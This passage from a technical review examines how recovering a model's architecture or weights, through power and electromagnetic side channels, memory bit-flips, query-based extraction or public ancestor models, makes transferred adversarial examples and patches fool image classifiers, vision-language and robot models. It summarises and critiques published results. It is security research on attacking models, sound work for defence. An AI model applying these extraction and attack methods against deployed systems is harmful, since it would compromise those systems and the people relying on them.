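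Xiao and colleagues report mean gains over an ensemble of 22.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100. As noted earlier, though, their "ensemble" appears to be an average of separate attacks, so these figures mostly show that the right architecture beats one picked at random. The best surrogate with a different architecture is a harder baseline to beat:

| Target | Best different architecture, CIFAR-10 | Gain from the reconstruction, CIFAR-10 | Gain from the reconstruction, CIFAR-100 |
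|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17% (VGG) | 27 points | 26 points |
| VGG | 40% (ResNet-101) | 9 | 3 |
| ResNet-34 | 60% (ResNet-101) | 4 | 6 |
| ResNet-101 | 56% (ResNet-34) | 0 | 3 |
| ViT | 20% (AlexNet or VGG) | 39 | 15 |

Measured this way, the mean gain is 15.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on CIFAR-100. Most of it comes from AlexNet and the transformer. The gains of three or four points could easily be due to chance differences between training runs.

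Using FGSM also makes the results harder to interpret. In the power-cable study, PGD with the exact architecture succeeded 92% of the time against ResNet-34 and 93% against ResNet-101, compared with 68% and 58% with FGSM in ModelSpy. The two studies attacked different networks, but a stronger attack would probably have raised most of ModelSpy's success rates, and might have raised them more for the wrong architectures than for the right ones.

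Xiao and colleagues also report no white-box result. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction raised the success rate from 20% to 59%. If FGSM computed on the target itself would succeed 70% of the time, the reconstruction closed 39 of the 50 percentage points between the baseline and the white-box rate, or 78% of the gap. If it would succeed 90% of the time, the share is 39 of 70, or 56%. One-step attacks often fail even with full access, so there is no good reason to assume a white-box rate of 100%. Running FGSM on the five targets would have provided the actual rates. The released code reproduces the main reconstruction results but not the attack.

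### How separate are the two families?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on VGG or either of the two ResNets fooled the other convolutional networks 36% to 60% of the time, but fooled the transformer 12% to 20% of the time. Examples made on the transformer fooled the convolutional networks 6% to 14% of the time. An attacker who mistakes a transformer for a convolutional network, or the reverse, will therefore succeed much less often than one who confuses two ResNets.

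However, AlexNet is also a convolutional network, and it was just as hard to fool. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-34 fooled AlexNet 11% of the time and the transformer 13%. On CIFAR-100, AlexNet was the best of the four convolutional surrogates against the transformer, with a success rate of 38%, compared with 18% to 22% for the others. The transformer may have been hard to fool partly because, like AlexNet, it was unlike the other networks in this set.

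The test included only one transformer, so we also can't tell how much of the 39 points came from having its exact layers. Another transformer might have worked nearly as well. If so, even a poor reconstruction would be useful, since a system that gets 70% of the layers right can probably still tell attention from convolution. Xiao and colleagues could have tested this by trying attacks with reconstructions from unfamiliar GPUs, but they did not.

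Results on ImageNet suggest that the architecture family matters less when the surrogate is a transformer and the attacker uses a method designed for one. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests several such methods with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The best, LL2S, thins out and shuffles the surrogate's attention while computing the gradient. Starting from a ViT, it fooled four convolutional networks 84.3% of the time on average and three other transformers 85.8%. For ATT, which rescales the gradient in each layer, the averages were 70.1% and 75.0%. ATA fooled VGG-16 87.0% of the time but Swin, which is also a transformer, only 8.4%.

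### Getting from a convolutional surrogate to a transformer

The opposite direction is harder, but here too the attack method makes a large difference. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same benchmark gives these average success rates for untargeted attacks:

| Method | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| FGSM with momentum, ten steps | 49.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% |
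| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% |

FGSM, the method in the ModelSpy test, fooled the convolutional networks almost three times as often as the transformers. With OPS the difference was only four points. Someone using OPS could gain at most 9.4 points by learning this ViT's architecture, far less than the 39 points that Xiao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. However, the benchmark's budget was about twice as large, and a smaller budget would leave more room to improve on OPS.

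Adding convolutional surrogates helps less than choosing a better attack method. A joint momentum attack on four convolutional surrogates fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, which is more than double the rate for ResNet-50 alone but about a third of what OPS achieved using only ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would probably do better with at least one transformer in the ensemble.

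One explanation for the difficulty is that the two kinds of network respond to different levels of detail. In *Season*, Wang, Gao and Xu (2026) divided the energy of the input gradient at high frequencies (fine texture) by its energy at low frequencies (coarse shapes). The ratio was 1.75 for a ResNet-50 and 0.88 for a ViT. Much of a perturbation computed on the ResNet is therefore fine texture, which has less effect on the transformer. The versions of CLIP described earlier differed in the same direction.

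Season, the method, tries to correct the mismatch. It blurs the gradient to obtain the coarse part and treats what is left as the fine part. It then builds a separate perturbation from each, δ_L and δ_H, and removes from the fine one whatever points in the same direction as the coarse one:

δ_H − (δ_H · δ_L / ‖δ_L‖²) δ_L

The method also weakens the fine perturbation on the parts of the image that most influence the surrogate, to avoid disturbing the main object's shape.

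In a test on 1,024 images, splitting the gradient into two parts raised a momentum attack's success against ViT from 29.9% to 33.9% and left its success against ResNet-101 almost unchanged. This is consistent with the frequency explanation. But the full method did little to narrow the gap in attack success between the two families. When added to eight existing attacks from a ResNet-50, it raised success by an average of 6.0 points against ViT and 5.5 against ResNet-101, where several attacks were already close to 100%. The highest rate against ViT was 55.8%. A much older method, randomly resizing and padding the image while computing the gradient, had already reached 53.4% alone.

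Other recent methods have also made some progress. *NAT* (2025) trains attacks on individual neurons of a VGG-16. These attacks fooled seven transformers 25.0% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method in the test. With 40 queries to the target, the rate rose to 53.5%. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an image generator to concentrate its changes on regions that matter to both a VGG and a vision transformer. It also uses the target's answers to choose among candidate images during the attack, so its results can't show how well the images transfer without that feedback.

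An attacker can also use a surrogate trained to resist adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* found that such surrogates improve transfer within and between the two families by about the same relative amount. Using one should therefore help the attacker, but the model family should still matter.

### Other attacks with recovered architectures

*Extracting Proxy Models from Side-Channel Insights to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did measure attack success. The attackers use side-channel data from a hardware accelerator to recover the target's layers, their settings and the skip connections, then build surrogates from them. According to the abstract, up to 72.34% of the adversarial examples transferred, and the surrogates improved untargeted transfer by up to 30% over off-the-shelf ones. They also produced 5.5% more transferable examples against a target with a denoiser, which tries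 to remove the perturbation before classification.

The 30% is a best case, so the typical gain could be much smaller. It is also unclear whether the figure is in percentage points or a relative increase. If the off-the-shelf surrogates succeeded 50% of the time, for example, the improved rate would be 80% in the first case and 65% in the second. The gain is roughly in line with the larger ones in the ModelSpy test, but little more can be concluded from the comparison.

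*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) focused on transformers. The attacker rents part of a cloud GPU and reads the whole card's power use and temperature with a standard Nvidia tool that needs no administrator rights. From two minutes of readings, a classifier identified which of four families a vision transformer belonged to, with an average accuracy of 84.8%. Within the families tested, further classifiers always got the number of attention heads right. But the training and test readings came from the same eight public models, so the system only had to recognise models it had been trained on, whereas ModelSpy had to reconstruct new ones.

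Chaudhuri and colleagues then built surrogates for two of Google's vision transformers. Against the smaller one, FGSM succeeded 83.4% of the time and PGD 94.9%. Against the larger one, both succeeded 98.6% of the time. The paper reports no comparison with a surrogate of another architecture, so these rates do not show that the recovered details helped. It also does not state the perturbation budget or how the researchers trained the surrogates. Both targets are public models, and if the surrogates started from the same public weights, the attacks were close to white-box.

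### Large language models

Nobody seems to have measured whether recovering a large language model's architecture makes a transfer attack on it more successful. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model, with errors in about 9% of the layer sequence. They also recorded signals from Llama in which the attention and feed-forward layers should be detectable, but they did not attack either model. Large models are also harder to reconstruct because operators often split them across several GPUs that all emit signals at once.

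Chaudhuri and colleagues copied a small German-to-English translation model, using the number of layers and attention heads they had recovered. The copy's translations scored about 93.5 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, and the score hardly changed when they varied the width of the feed-forward layers, which they had not recovered. This suggests that a copy can behave much like the original without matching every detail. This is not direct evidence about adversarial examples, which they did not test on language models.

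Most other side-channel work on language models has different aims. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) tries to recover a model's output and the user's prompt, while *Kraken* (2026) works towards extracting weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for identifying architectural details of models on phones and similar devices. It warns that partial recovery of a model makes targeted attacks possible, but does not measure the effect.

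Knowing the architecture might well help less against large language models than against image classifiers. Most large language models are transformers of a similar design, so a guessed surrogate would resemble the target more than a VGG resembles a vision transformer. Attacks on text also work differently, since the attacker has to change whole words or word fragments and cannot shift every input value by a tiny amount.

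The closest evidence comes from models that take both images and text. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that targeted attacks transferred notably better between models, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, whose vision encoders (the parts that process the image) are similar. But InstructBLIP was built from BLIP-2, and its vision encoder was kept frozen during training, so the two models share weights as well as an architecture. The shared weights may explain much of the transfer.

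## When weights are recovered or shared as well as architecture

An attacker who knows the target's architecture still has to train the surrogate's weights, and this weakens some attacks much more than others. Against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the same-architecture surrogate of Maia and colleagues came within about two percentage points of a white-box attack, but against VGG-11 it fell 35 points short. Information about the target's weights can close most of the gap. The attacker might extract the weights from the target, or start from the same public model as the target's developers.

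Information about weights doesn't always help, though. In one experiment, power-consumption data brought a surrogate's weights closer to the target's, but attacks built on the surrogate transferred no better.

### Copying the whole network

If the attacker's copy computes the same function as the target, the two have the same input gradients and there is no white-box gap. The copy doesn't need identical weights. Because ReLU only replaces negative values with zero, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights w and bias b by any positive number c, and divide its outgoing weight a by c, without changing the result:

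(a/c) · ReLU(c(w · x + b)) = a · ReLU(w · x + b)

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) built such a copy, which they call functionally equivalent, from queries alone. A ReLU network's output changes linearly with its input, except where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds a point where one neuron switches and compares the slopes on either side. From the difference, the attacker can compute that neuron's incoming weights, up to the scale c and a sign that further queries settle. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can solve for the second, and a short training run corrects most of the numerical errors.

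Jagielski and colleagues then ran 20 steps of PGD on the copies, allowing perturbations of up to 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. Every adversarial example that fooled a copy also fooled its target. This held even for the largest network, whose copy gave a different label from the original on about 0.7% of normal digits.

These networks had a single hidden layer and between 50,000 and 400,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Deeper networks are harder to copy this way because the attacker cannot easily tell which layer a switching neuron belongs to, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. The attack also needs the target's raw scores at 64-bit precision, which a public service is unlikely to return.

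The same researchers tested how close an attacker can get by training alone. They trained copies on a target's answers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using the target's exact training set-up. With different random seeds, the copies and the target agreed on the labels of 93.4% of normal test images but only 67.1% of adversarial ones. With the same seeds, which left only the graphics processor's randomness, the figures were 93.7% and 73.6%. These are not attack success rates, since two models can give different labels that are both wrong. But they show that an attacker can know the architecture, the data and the training recipe and still not reproduce the target's behaviour on adversarial inputs.

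Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, copied deeper networks using a side channel. They measured a microcontroller's electromagnetic radiation to tell whether a neuron was on or off. This let them extract the network one layer at a time, even though the target's only output was its top label. They knew the architecture in advance. The two targets, both CIFAR-10 image classifiers, were a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights and a shortened MobileNet, a convolutional network, with 5,234.

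According to the abstract, 95.8% and 96.7% of the adversarial examples transferred from the copies to the targets, close to white-box performance. The detailed results differ from these figures and vary by attack. With 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, the rates were 97.5% for the fully connected network and 98.6% for the MobileNet. The lowest rate across the three attacks was 90.3%.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the weights. Coqueret and colleagues trained a surrogate with the same architecture on the target's outputs for random inputs, and it gave the same label as the MobileNet on only 21.1% of test images. But they do not report how well its adversarial examples transferred. The targets also misclassified at least 40% of normal test images, and the transfer rates may include those images. Finally, the researchers assumed that a single measurement always reveals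 a neuron's state. In their tests, one measurement was right 85.9% of the time, and a majority vote over seven measurements was needed to exceed 99%.

The copies were less exact than one might expect from the transfer rates. They agreed with their targets on 93.2% and 88.4% of normal images, and the largest errors in individual weights were about 9 and 13. Some of the error in the weights may be harmless. For example, adding the same numbers to the last-layer weights of every class changes neither the labels nor the probabilities.

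### Recovering some of the bits

An attacker may not need all of the weights. *DeepSteal* recovers some of them from the memory of a machine that the attacker shares with the target. Repeatedly reading certain rows of memory can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, and whether it flips depends on the data on either side. By watching for flips in their own memory, the attacker can work out bits of the target's weights.

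The targets stored each weight as an 8-bit number. The first bit gives the sign, and each further bit halves the range of possible values. To build the surrogate, the attacker fixes any weight whose eight bits are all known, then trains the others, pulling partly known weights towards the middle of their possible range and learning the rest without this constraint. The attacker knows the architecture and has 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 images, about 8% of the training set.

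The next table shows the target's accuracy under seven steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, so a lower figure means a better attack. A round is one cycle of placing the target's data in memory and reading bits from it. In these versions of the attack, the surrogate used only the sign bits:

| What the attacker had | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 61.3% | 62.7% | 61.2% |
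| Architecture and signs from 1,500 rounds | 50.4% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| Architecture and signs from 3,000 rounds | 8.1% | 4.6% | 26.9% |
| Architecture and signs from 4,000 rounds | 1.6% | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| All weights (white-box) | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |

After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had the signs of about 90% of the weights, which make up less than an eighth of all the bits. Knowing these signs closed 97% of the gap between the architecture-only surrogate and the white-box attack for ResNet-18, 98% for ResNet-34 and 75% for VGG-11. Adding the other recovered bits made almost no difference for the ResNets and lowered VGG-11's accuracy by less than two points.

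However, the architecture-only surrogates had so little training data that they classified only 71% to 73% of normal images correctly, compared with 90% to 93% for the targets. Maia and colleagues trained their same-architecture surrogates on the full dataset and attacked with almost the same budget. Their attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 2.3%, about as low as the attack with stolen signs. An attacker with plenty of data would therefore gain little from the weights of a ResNet-18.

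On VGG-11, by contrast, the fully trained surrogate of Maia and colleagues reduced accuracy to 39.8%, while the stolen signs and 8% of the data reduced it to 18.6%. The comparison is rough because the two studies attacked separately trained networks, but the signs seem to have helped the attack more here than the other 92% of the training data.

The stolen bits could help simply by making the surrogate a better classifier. A further test in *DeepSteal* suggests that they do more than that. The researchers gave one surrogate the recovered bits but only 1% of the training data, and compared it with the architecture-only surrogate trained on 8%:

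| Target | Surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy on normal images | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Architecture only, 8% of data | 73.2% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18 | With recovered bits, 1% of data | 71.2% | 44.5% |
| VGG-11 | Architecture only, 8% of data | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| VGG-11 | With recovered bits, 1% of data | 68.7% | 51.9% |

The surrogates with recovered bits were slightly worse classifiers, yet their attacks lowered the target's accuracy by a further 17 and 9 points. Results on German traffic signs were similar. An architecture-only surrogate classified 98.7% of normal images correctly, almost matching the target's 99.1%, but its attack left the target 68.3% accurate. An attack using a surrogate with recovered bits lowered this to 43.5%, and a white-box attack lowered it to 4.3%.

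Partial weights are only useful if the attacker trains the surrogate well. With the bits from 3,000 rounds, attacks from an ordinarily trained surrogate reduced the victim ResNet-18's accuracy to 31.3%, while training that pulls weights towards the middle of their range reduced it to 5.2%. With the bits from only 1,500 rounds, the second method did slightly worse on VGG-11 than using no bits, probably because it constrained the weights too tightly based on too little information.

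Recovered bits also helped much less against adversarially trained targets. Attacks that used them lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 80.4% to 76.8% and a VGG-11's from 76.6% to 70.3%, while white-box attacks lowered the two accuracies to 43.1% and 35.7%. The attacks with recovered bits therefore caused only about 10% and 15% of the white-box drop in accuracy. This may be partly because the method trains its surrogates on normal images.

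### Closer weights without better transfer

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks using Switching Power Information* (Li and Merkel, 2021) also gave the attacker the architecture and some information about the weights, but this information did not help the attack. The target was a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each of which outputs 0 or 1. On a digital chip, a neuron uses power when its output switches from 0 to 1. Li and Merkel assumed the attacker could measure how many hidden neurons switched on between one image and the next, and simulated these measurements.

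They trained surrogates on the target's labels, with and without an extra penalty for getting the number of switches wrong. With all 60,000 training images, the penalty reduced the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and target's weights from 0.13 to about 0.087, which they reported as an improvement of up to 30%. But the share of FGSM examples that transferred stayed about the same, and sometimes fell.

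The improvement looks smaller after taking square roots, with the typical difference per weight falling from about 0.36 to 0.29, or by less than a fifth. Identical weights give identical gradients, so a surrogate whose weights are close enough to the target's must be a good one, but this surrogate's weights were still far from the target's.

At that distance, moving the surrogate's weights closer to the target's does not necessarily improve the gradient alignment, which determines how well small perturbations transfer. For example, in a linear model with score w · x, the input gradient is w. Suppose the target's weights are (1, 0). A surrogate with weights (3, 0) is a distance of 2 away, but its gradient points in the same direction as the target's. A surrogate with weights (0, 0.5) is only about 1.1 away, but its gradient is perpendicular to the target's, so to first order its attack would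 not change the target's score.

Hidden layers weaken the connection further. Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its function. In a ReLU network, the gradient also depends on which neurons are on. A small error in one neuron's weights can switch it off for a particular image and remove its whole contribution to the gradient. If the output depends heavily on that neuron, this can do more harm than larger errors elsewhere.

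In a master's thesis, Li (2021) found that the surrogate's weights moved further from the target's as the surrogate learned from more of the target's answers. The angle between the two sets of weights stayed at about 90 degrees, as one would expect of two unrelated lists of numbers. Transfer still improved steadily for weaker attacks. The surrogate was learning to behave more like the target while using different weights.

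Li and Merkel suggest that the power data did not help because many different patterns of switching produce the same total, so training can match the total without finding the right pattern. For instance, if 20 of the 100 neurons switch on, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets. The sign bits in *DeepSteal* are much more informative because each belongs to a known weight in a known position.

This is a single small experiment with unusual binary neurons. Their true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the researchers replaced it with the gradient of a smooth curve for training, and presumably for the attack. Power data might help more with ordinary neurons, or with a better way of fitting the totals. But the result is a good reason to judge extracted weights by how well attacks transfer rather than by how close the weights are to the originals.

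### Weights inherited from a public model

Attackers can sometimes get approximate weights without extracting them from the target. Many developers fine-tune a public pretrained model, which means training it further on their own task. An attacker who knows which public model a developer used can download it.

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, found that pretraining makes a target much easier to copy. They trained surrogates on the target's answers to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, always starting from a pretrained network. The table shows the accuracy of each target and its surrogates on the target's own task:

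| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5-layer network trained from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9-layer network trained from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Matching the architecture raised surrogate accuracy by about five points against the pretrained targets. Even VGG-16, which cannot share a ResNet's weights, did far better against those targets than either surrogate did against the networks trained from scratch. Pretraining seems to have mattered more than matching the architecture, although the networks trained from scratch also had different designs and optimisers. Atli and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test adversarial examples, and the traffic-sign results in *DeepSteal*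 show that an accurate surrogate may still work poorly for attacks.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested attacks mainly on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot by turning a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Its developers fine-tuned it from Prismatic-7B, a public model that processes images and text. The attacker has Prismatic-7B, which the researchers call OpenVLA's ancestor, but cannot access OpenVLA.

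The attack places a patch somewhere in the camera's view. The patch covers 5% of the image, and its pixels can take any value, so this is not the kind of faint change that earlier experiments allowed. The attacker designs one patch for all images by making the ancestor's internal description of a patched scene as different as possible from its description of the original. The researchers made patches in the same way on two other public models, and tested them all on simulated tasks such as moving objects. The table shows how often the robot completed its task, so a lower figure again means a better attack:

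| Source of the patch | Relation to OpenVLA | Average task success |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | None | 68.75% |
| Random pixels | None | 48.98% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Different language model and different set of vision encoders | 49.03% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same underlying language model, different vision encoder | 44.58% |
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 35.5% |

The patch from the ancestor lowered task success by 33 points, but a patch of random pixels lowered it by 20. The random patch is the better baseline, and the ancestor's benefit over it was 13.5 points. The benefit was 4.4 points for LLaVA, which is partly related, and zero for PaliGemma. Each average covers at least 2,000 trials, so its standard error is about one point. The ancestor's advantage is clearly larger than that, but LLaVA's is less certain.

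Pang and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on OpenVLA with the same kind of patch, so the exact share of the gap closed is unknown. Task success cannot fall below zero, so a white-box attack could gain at most 49 points over the random patch. The ancestor's 13.5 points would therefore be at least 28% of the gap. Measured from LLaVA instead, the share would be at least 20%.

The attack also worked on UniVLA, another robot model derived from Prismatic-7B. UniVLA's success rate was 67.55% with a patch of random pixels and 48.05% with the patch made using Prismatic-7B. The attacker didn't need images from the simulated tasks either. Patches made with photographs of real robots left OpenVLA with a success rate of 35.25%, practically the same as before.

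The researchers attribute the ordering of the three public models to architectural distance. That may be part of the explanation, but OpenVLA inherited its starting weights as well as its layers from Prismatic-7B, while LLaVA and PaliGemma differ from OpenVLA in their layers, weights and training data. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the architecture contributed. The same problem affected the comparison of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which also share weights. Isolating the architecture would require training a second model with Prismatic's design from different starting weights, then comparing patches made on it with patches made on Prismatic-7B. If they worked equally well, the inherited weights would not matter.

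A patch made on a model's ancestor doesn't always work well. A third robot model, π0.5, descends from PaliGemma-3B. It completed 96.6% of its tasks without a patch, 94.6% with random pixels and 93.65% with a patch made on PaliGemma-3B, so the attack had almost no effect. A patch made on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, lowered the rate to 87.7%. However, the attacker designed that patch to disrupt OpenVLA's movements, not its internal description of the scene, so the larger drop may come from the method.

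Pang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the failure. The developers of π0.5 changed a large fraction of PaliGemma's weights during fine-tuning, so the public version's gradients may no longer be close to the target's. π0.5 also generates its movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting sequence, which may smooth out the effect of the patch. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, an attacker who knows which model the target was fine-tuned from also needs to know how much fine-tuning changed the weights.

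## Same architecture, different training: ordinary and robust models

Two networks with the same architecture can still be poor surrogates for each other if only one was trained to resist attacks. In one test, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, compared with about 7% for examples made on robust networks with other architectures. An attacker who recovers the architecture but wrongly assumes ordinary training can therefore do worse than one who uses a robust surrogate with a different architecture.

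### What adversarial training changes

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 network. It looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average worst-case loss:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, typically with a few steps of PGD, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The layers and their connections stay the same.

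The input gradients change a great deal. For a small ε, the worst-case loss is about

L(θ, x, y) + ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

plus a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. Training therefore shrinks the gradient and smooths the loss. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects at different training budgets. Even mild adversarial training made the loss much smoother, and stronger training added little. Meanwhile, the network's gradients aligned less and less with those of ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because the network learns from images unlike natural ones. A little robustness can therefore improve a surrogate for attacking ordinary models, while a lot can make it worse.

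Robust networks also seem to rely on different parts of an image from ordinary ones. In an example from *Defense That Attacks*, a robust DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the shared-features explanation, since adversarial training penalises a network for using fragile features.

### Pairs with the same architecture

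Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in their 2026 work on shared vulnerabilities, ran seven attacks between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 500 ImageNet-style images that all the models had classified correctly. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | Ordinary model, white-box | Ordinary surrogate, robust target | Robust surrogate, ordinary target | Robust model, white-box |
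|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 32.2 |
| FAP | 99.6 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 30.0 |
| BFA | 99.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| P2FA | 94.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| AWT | 99.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| OPS | 96.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| MEF | 100.0 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 18.6 |

No transfer attack exceeded 6.4% in either direction. For comparison, Hwang and colleagues found a typical rate of 69% between ordinary ResNet-50s that differed only in their random initialisation, though with twice the budget.

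These results don't show whether the matching architecture helped a little or not at all. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked three robust networks using an ordinary WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet with wider layers, as the surrogate, again with a budget of 4/255. One of the targets was also a WideResNet-50-2. Nine attacks that used only this surrogate succeeded on average 1.8% of the time against the matching target, 2.1% against a ResNet-50 and 1.5% against a ResNet-18. Each of the nine did slightly worse against the matching target than against the ResNet-50, so matching the architecture gave practically no advantage when the surrogate had ordinary training and the target was robust.

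Attacks can also transfer poorly from a model to a robust version trained from its weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also attacked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with four different vision encoders. One was the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the others (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) were versions of CLIP made robust by further training. All four had the same architecture, and the rest of LLaVA stayed the same. With a budget of 4/255, attacks made using the ordinary encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against the robust ones. Attacks between the robust encoders succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, in some cases close to the white-box rates of 13% to 14%. An attacker who downloads the public model that a robust model was trained from may therefore gain very little.

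### Robust models with different architectures

A success rate of 7% means something different for a target that a white-box attack always fools and one that it fools a third of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also report a normalised rate:

normalised transfer success = transfer success rate / white-box success rate on the target

A value of 100% means there is no white-box gap. The next table gives the normalised rates for PGD among four robust classifiers with a budget of 4/255, calculated from the published success rates:

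| Robust surrogate | ResNet-50 target | ConvNeXt target | ViT target | Swin target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| ConvNeXt | 21% | – | 18% | 15% |
| ViT | 23% | 11% | – | 17% |
| Swin | 22% | 15% | 32% | – |

The average is 18%. For the robust ResNet-50, all three other architectures reached 21% to 23%, while the ordinary ResNet-50 reached about 1% (0.4 / 32.2). The highest rate in the table is from Swin to ViT, both transformers, but the attack from ViT to Swin was no better than several attacks between transformers and convolutional networks.

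The normalised rate divides an attack's transfer success rate by its success rate with full access, so it can be high even when the attack does badly at both. P2FA transferred from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one only 0.6% of the time, but its normalised rate is 30% because the white-box version succeeded only 2.0% of the time. That is a ratio of three images to ten. Dividing instead by the success rate of PGD, the best white-box attack, would give 2%.

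Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared maps of models' input gradients to find out why robust models share weaknesses. Each map marks a pixel value as +1 or −1 by the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient is smaller in size than a threshold. The cosine between two maps was positive for pairs of robust classifiers and close to zero for any pair that included an ordinary one. Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients directly on 1,000 images and also found, as the first-order account would predict, that robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even across very different architectures.

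A model can also get its robustness from a purifier, which cleans the image before it reaches the classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put eight purifiers in front of one ordinary ResNet-50 and gave the attacker the classifier's exact weights. PGD computed on the classifier alone succeeded 100% of the time without a purifier but only 16% on average with one. When the attacker included a ninth purifier in the surrogate and averaged the gradient over several random runs, the rate rose to 79%. Even with the classifier's exact weights, the attacker needed to know that a purifier was present to succeed often.

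### What a budget of 16/255 measures

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the common budget of 16/255 can overstate transfer, because such a large change may damage parts of the image that any model needs. A model can then fail without sharing any particular weakness with the surrogate. When OPS used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack three other ordinary models, reducing the budget to 4/255 cut its average untargeted success rate from 71.9% to 14.3%.

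But a large perturbation is not enough to fool these models. With the full 16/255, PGD from the same surrogate succeeded only 6.2% of the time. With the same budget, PGD on a robust Swin fooled four ordinary models 78.5% of the time on average. The perturbation must also have the right structure, even if that structure works by changing what the image appears to show. The argument for a smaller budget is stronger for measuring gradient alignment than for finding out what an attacker could do.

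The same test shows some benefit from a matching architecture despite different training. Attacks built on the robust Swin fooled the ordinary Swin 95.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% to 79.0% for the other three. The ordinary Swin was not especially easy to fool with OPS attacks built on a ResNet-50, so the matching architecture probably helped, though shared pretraining could also explain part of the difference.

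Success rates against robust targets can also be misleading because they may depend little on the attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, three attacks on an ensemble of four ordinary networks, again with a budget of 16/255, succeeded against an adversarially trained target 41.6%, 43.4% and 43.8% of the time. Against Swin, the same attacks' success rates ranged from 9.9% to 67.4%. Much of the rate against the robust model may come from images that it gets wrong anyway, or would get wrong under almost any disturbance. Normalising doesn't remove the effect of the budget either. For the four robust classifiers above, PGD's average normalised rate rises from 18% at 4/255 to 43% at 16/255.

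### Matching the target's training across 181 models

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the effect of training on a much larger scale. They ran nine untargeted attacks with 18 surrogates and 163 targets. The robust models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, and the surrogates included its worst, median and best performers on each dataset. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rate, averaged over the nine attacks:

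| Targets | Ordinary surrogates | Worst robust surrogate | Median robust surrogate | Best robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

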